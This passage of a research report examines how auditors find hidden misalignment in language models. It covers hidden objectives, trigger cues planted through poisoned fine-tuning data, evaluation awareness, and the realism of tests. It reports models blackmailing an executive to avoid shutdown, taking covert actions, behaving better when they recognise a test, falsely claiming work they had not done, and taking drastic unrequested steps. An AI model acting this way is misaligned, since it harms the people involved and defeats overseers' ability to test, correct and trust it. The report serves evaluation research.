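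Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score answers during training, and also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer could, and did not identify it. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and the teams may have differed in skill as well as access. But the result suggests that skilled people can miss a fault through conversation alone that they would find if they could also look at the training data.

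### A cue that nobody would try

The model trained on poisonous fish recipes is a hard case for any auditor. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the recipes were poisonous. They asked each model eight general questions in two versions, one of which mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. The ordinary versions produced no misaligned answers with any mixture, and the versions that mentioned fish or the sea sometimes produced few. With 20 per cent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 1.4 per cent of the time when asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner party.

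A standard set of factual questions also did not reveal the fish model's misalignment. Models that are misaligned in every context, such as those trained only on insecure code, tend to answer these questions less truthfully, but the fish model answered them as accurately as the original GPT-4o.

An auditor that did not know about the recipes would mention the sea only by chance, so almost all the difficulty lies in choosing the subject. Suppose that one in 100 of its conversations mentions the sea, and that each of these has a 4.3 per cent chance of a misaligned answer, as the question about the maritime industry did. An audit of 362 conversations, the number Anthropic used per model, would then have only a 14 per cent chance of containing a misaligned answer about the sea. If someone thought to ask about the sea, 50 conversations about it would have an 89 per cent chance of revealing the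 fault.

Adaptive search works best when the target's answers give some sign that a prompt is close to the cue. The fish model gave no misaligned answers about a road trip, so an auditor that saw only those answers would have no reason to ask about a fishing trip. A propensity bound might detect a difference too small to appear in 100 answers, but only if the probability of misbehaviour rises gradually as prompts get closer to the sea.

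Standard ways of repairing a model can also create hidden cues for misaligned behaviour. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmless chat into the insecure code used for training, the instruction to format answers as a Python string became such a cue in both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned, usual format | Misaligned, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
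| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When the cue was present, reducing the insecure code from 90 to 20 per cent of the training data barely reduced GPT-4o's misbehaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Even after all 10,000, models could pass the usual questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding task.

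These unexpected cues resemble the data that the model learned to misbehave from. Outside auditors rarely have access to the training data, but an auditor who does could list its subjects and formats and try each as a cue. That would be much more efficient than writing more scenarios at random, and may be one reason access to the data helped in the hidden-objective test.

Looking inside a model may not reveal a hidden behaviour before it is triggered. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who worked on the fish experiment, discussed models trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. He thought they might recognise a hidden malicious behaviour once something had triggered it, but he was less optimistic that they could discover an inactive one or work out its trigger.

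### When a search finds nothing

A single confirmed failure proves that a model can misbehave, however the auditor found it, but a search that finds none is much harder to interpret. The rule of three requires independent cases drawn from the distribution that testers care about, whereas an auditor chooses its cases, bases each attempt on the previous ones, and draws its ideas from a set of seeds written for other purposes.

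Applying the rule to 362 clean transcripts would give an upper bound of about 0.8 per cent on the failure rate. At best, this bound would apply to further audits with the same seeds and auditors, and even that is doubtful because each seed appears twice and its two conversations are likely to have similar results. The bound would not apply to deployment, where the situations occur in different proportions and some do not appear in the seeds at all. The failure rate in deployment could be higher than 0.8 per cent if customers often mention a cue that the auditor never tried, or far lower because the auditor deliberately looks for failures.

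Sometimes the auditor builds the right situation but the target overlooks the opportunity to misbehave. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was likely because the opportunities now came later and among more routine material, so some models missed or ignored them. A clean score on such a transcript is weak evidence of what the model would do if it noticed the opportunity.

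A tester can still learn something from a search that finds nothing by estimating the search's sensitivity, the chance that it would find a fault if one existed. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. The table shows how likely they should think a fault is after such a search, assuming no false alarms.

| Chance that the search would find the fault | Probability of a fault after a clean search |
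|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 10% |

Planting faults is the obvious way to estimate an auditor's sensitivity, but it only measures sensitivity to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. An auditor might find every model with a hidden instruction to flatter its users and miss every model with a cue like the fish. Running the audit ten more times would help if the first search had missed the fault by bad luck. But if none of the seeds leads to the cue, the audit's sensitivity stays close to zero, and the tester should still put the probability of a fault at about 10 per cent.

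## What do contrived tests show about deployment?

An automated auditor often invents the company, staff and emails that a model encounters in a test. The results can make the model look worse than it is if the invented situation pushed it into misbehaviour that would never occur in real use. They can also make it look better than it is if it behaved well because it recognised the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and a model may have it without mentioning it.

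### The blackmail experiment

Both problems arise in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's best-known experiment of this kind. Lynch, Wright and colleagues had 16 models from several companies manage email at a fictional firm and gave them the goal of promoting American industry. The emails showed that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to threaten him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

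In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was a test. This suggests that recognising a test restrains the model, but the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. For example, reasoning that leads towards blackmail may also lead the model to call the situation real. Both rates are also far below 96 per cent, so asking the question may have changed the model's behaviour.

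### What does the blackmail prove?

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the scenario is too bizarre to interpret, because it is unclear what its real equivalent would be or whether the supposed misbehaviour would be wrong there. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the experiment was meant as an existence proof. Anthropic had worked hard to train its models not to do such things, even in unrealistic scenarios, and Claude did one anyway without being told to misbehave.

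Hubinger's reply answers much of the objection, because the blackmail clearly went against Anthropic's intentions and so counts as misaligned. But we can't infer how often a behaviour occurs from proof that it can occur. A 96 per cent failure rate in one scenario adds almost nothing to the failure rate in deployment if that scenario almost never occurs.

The experiment also does not explain why the models resorted to blackmail. A researcher at AISI distinguishes between showing that safety training fails and showing why. The blackmail is strong evidence that current training does not reliably prevent flagrant misbehaviour, but it does not show whether the models reasoned that they had to survive to reach their goal, as some theories of misalignment predict, or played the villain in what looked like a thriller. The difference matters because developers might fix role-playing easily, while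 a general tendency to resist shutdown could appear in many other situations.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare such studies to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, and did not measure how often apt signs would appear by chance. They also unknowingly cued the animals. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the scenario in the blackmail study ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the models. They conclude that the study reveals little about the models' propensity to blackmail or how common blackmail would be in real use.

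Some researchers recommend better control conditions. Many studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut down, and treat any resistance to shutdown as alarming. A control could use the same kind of conflict with a harmless subject. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. If it wavers as often as it resists shutdown, the resistance may reflect confusion over instructions rather than a wish to survive.

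Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors, whose willingness to play gangsters does not predict what they do offstage. The comparison fairly warns against inferring a model's motives from how it acts in a story. It is less reassuring about harm, because an agent that sends a threatening email while playing a role has still sent it. Testers need to know whether anything in real use would prompt the same role.

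### How often do models recognise a test?

Researchers measure evaluation awareness mainly by counting how often a model mentions being tested, asking it to tell tests from real use, or checking whether its internal activations differ between the two.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is the simplest method, but it misses any awareness that the model does not state. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Every model's activations distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The activations also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

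Asking a model directly probably gives something closer to an upper limit on how well it recognises tests, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. However, the scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Every model, whichever company made it, rated real conversations with Claude models as more real than those with other models. A model might also hide what it recognises, and nobody has tested for this.

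Summerfield and colleagues add that a model's ability to sort transcripts is different from an ability to tell that it is being tested itself. Similarly, being able to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones does not let a program detect whether its own computer is indoors.

Models' stated awareness of being tested has not risen as steadily as their ability to recognise tests. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in early 2025. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. But in AISI tests that gave models chances to sabotage safety research, the later Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned a possible test in 17.1 per cent of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment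 Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at recognising these tests when asked. A fall in stated awareness therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has become worse at recognising tests.

A test can become useless if the model says too often that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe a case from a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment for this reason.

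### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test might still behave as usual, so researchers have tried to change whether models believe they are being tested and measure the effect on their behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation made almost all the tested models mention tests more often and greatly reduced their bias. This is better evidence of causation than a comparison between runs in which a model happened to mention a test and runs in which it didn't, though an explicit note may have a stronger effect than a model's own unstated suspicion.

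Apollo Research and OpenAI found a similar effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The models' reasoning often mentioned being tested, so the researchers varied how much awareness of testing it showed. The more awareness it showed, the fewer covert actions the models took. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the fall after training came from the model recognising tests.

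By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their output mentioned being tested. The effect may depend on the behaviour. A model that recognises a test has an obvious reason to hide a bias, but no reason to change an answer it treats as harmless. Li and colleagues note that recognising a test could even make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

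### Why more samples do not help

Suppose a model takes a share r of test runs to be real. It misbehaves with probability p₁ in those runs and p₀ in the runs it takes to be tests. The expected failure rate in the test is then

r × p₁ + (1 − r) × p₀

More runs measure this total more precisely but do not bring it closer to p₁. If the model never takes the test to be real and p₀ is zero, the test will never produce a failure, however many times it is run. Importance sampling does not help either, because it measures the failure rate on the same recognisable input.

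Tests can also underestimate the rate of misbehaviour when the model recognises only some of them as tests. The table shows what happens in 10,000 runs if the model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 runs it takes to be real, and never in the others.

| Share of test runs the model takes to be real | Expected failures | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10% | 1 | 37% |
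| 1% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

If the tests find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate. But if the model takes all its real work to be real, its true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, more than three times the bound. Testers who knew r could correct for this by dividing the bound by r. At r = 1 per cent, the corrected bound would be 3 per cent, which is valid but too high to be much use, and at r = 0 there would be no bound.

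In practice, testers don't know r. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test removes only part of the problem. If a model recognises 80 per cent of tests but mentions this in only 20 per cent of all runs, it recognised the test in three-quarters of the remaining runs. Automated auditors can add to the bias, because they may go back and try another approach when the target mentions a test. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this may select for conversations in which the auditor fails to notice the target's awareness, though they expect the effect to be small for current models.

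Recognising a test biases the estimate only if the model is more or less suspicious in tests than in real use. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as fake-looking tool results. An agent asked to retrain its own successor might suspect a test because the request is so unusual. If it would be equally suspicious of a real request, the test still represents its behaviour in real use. Fake-looking tool results would not occur in real use, so the suspicion they cause can bias the estimate.

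### Building tests from real work

The most direct remedy is to copy the environment a model works in. Souly and colleagues studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and built a simulated version with similar tools and instructions. They had an auditor recreate ordinary tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code, so that only the environment differed from the original. When models compared the recreated sessions with real ones, most identified the simulation less often than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62 per cent of the time. In the sabotage tests, models also said less often that they were being tested.

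Every model could distinguish the sabotage tests from real work. The models often explained that the tests involved higher stakes and more sensitive subjects than AISI's everyday coding. None of the four models sabotaged the research, and every suspected case that people reviewed was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues caution that a model might commit sabotage only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, or when some untested trigger appears.

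In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of making Petri's audits more realistic. The first is critique refinement, in which the auditor drafts several versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the target model criticises the drafts, the auditor revises them, and the copy chooses the version that looks most like real use. The second is Dish, the add-on that runs the target inside real agent software such as Claude Code.

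The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which a copy of the target, shown one audit and one real conversation, picked the audit as more realistic. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the model could not tell them apart. The first two columns of figures cover 149 general scenarios, and the last two cover 24 coding scenarios, half of which were rewordings of the others.

| Target | General, ordinary Petri | General, with refinement | Coding, ordinary Petri | Coding, with Dish |
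|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods help, but the models still recognise most audits. Even after refinement, Opus 4.8 picked out the audit in 93 per cent of comparisons. Some of this recognition must come from the tasks themselves, since coding agents are seldom asked to sabotage a competitor. To remove that clue, Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 real Claude Code tasks and compared each with its original. Even the best single method fooled Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in fewer than 20 per cent of comparisons. AISI's simulated environment had come much closer to fooling earlier models. The two studies used different setups, but the gap suggests that realism good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

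Refinement reduced stated awareness in all four models, while Dish alone left it roughly unchanged. Refinement also made audits drift from the scenarios that researchers had written, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms often strayed from the original purpose. Because refinement gives a copy of the target this much influence over its own test, a misaligned model could steer the audit away from its faults, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

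A test can also start partway through a real agent session, as in the audits that *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes. The paper compares each audit's realism with that of the session it continues, which shows whether the auditor has made the situation less realistic. Of the 30 real sessions used for comparison, 10 contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone does not reveal that a session is an audit.

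### What do realistic tests find?

Making tests more realistic should reveal more misbehaviour if unrealistic tests mainly hid it, and less if they mainly provoked it. Both results have been found. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut sabotage to almost zero. In their own audits, refinement raised the average score for concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered it in GPT-5.5.

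The kind of misbehaviour also changed. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after finding proof of wrongdoing. In the realistic audits, it usually had someone in the organisation to turn to, and it raised its concerns with them instead. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests in ordinary audits, but in realistic ones it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning. The realistic sessions were longer, which gave Opus 4.8 more chances to claim it had done things it had not, and it did so more often. An unrealistic test can therefore exaggerate one fault and miss another in the same model.

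Ahlqvist and colleagues compared refinement with using a similar amount of computing on longer audits, which could run for up to 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches. The worst conversation from each longer audit showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audits did, but was less realistic. Longer audits are therefore better for showing that a behaviour can occur, and refined audits are better for judging how a model would behave in use.

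### Hiding the choice inside a task

Testers can also make an ethical choice less conspicuous. In a benchmark, they might ask a model whether a tourist in Thailand should choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter argues that this wording reveals the expected answer even if the model does not suspect a test, because people mostly discuss the two together when arguing that treks are cruel. In a newer benchmark, Travel Agent Compassion, the model books a holiday activity for a user. One of the three options involves cruelty to animals, but nobody mentions ethics. According to the newsletter, models that condemned elephant treks when asked directly booked them in this test.

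The result shows that stated values can be a poor guide to what an agent does, but evaluation awareness is only one possible reason. A model comparing prices and dates might miss the ethical issue or assume that the user has already considered it. To tell these explanations apart, testers could keep the booking task the same and add only a note that it is a test. If the model then stopped booking treks, evaluation awareness would be the likely explanation, although the note might also prompt it to look for a hidden problem. If it kept booking them, it more likely missed the issue or deferred to the user.

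Even when a test hides the choice, other parts of it may be unconvincing. The benchmark's designers first wrote the search results by hand, and models recognised them as artificial. The designers then used saved results from real searches, but at least one model identified these as out of date in its reasoning. The automated judge missed this remark, and a researcher found it only by chance.
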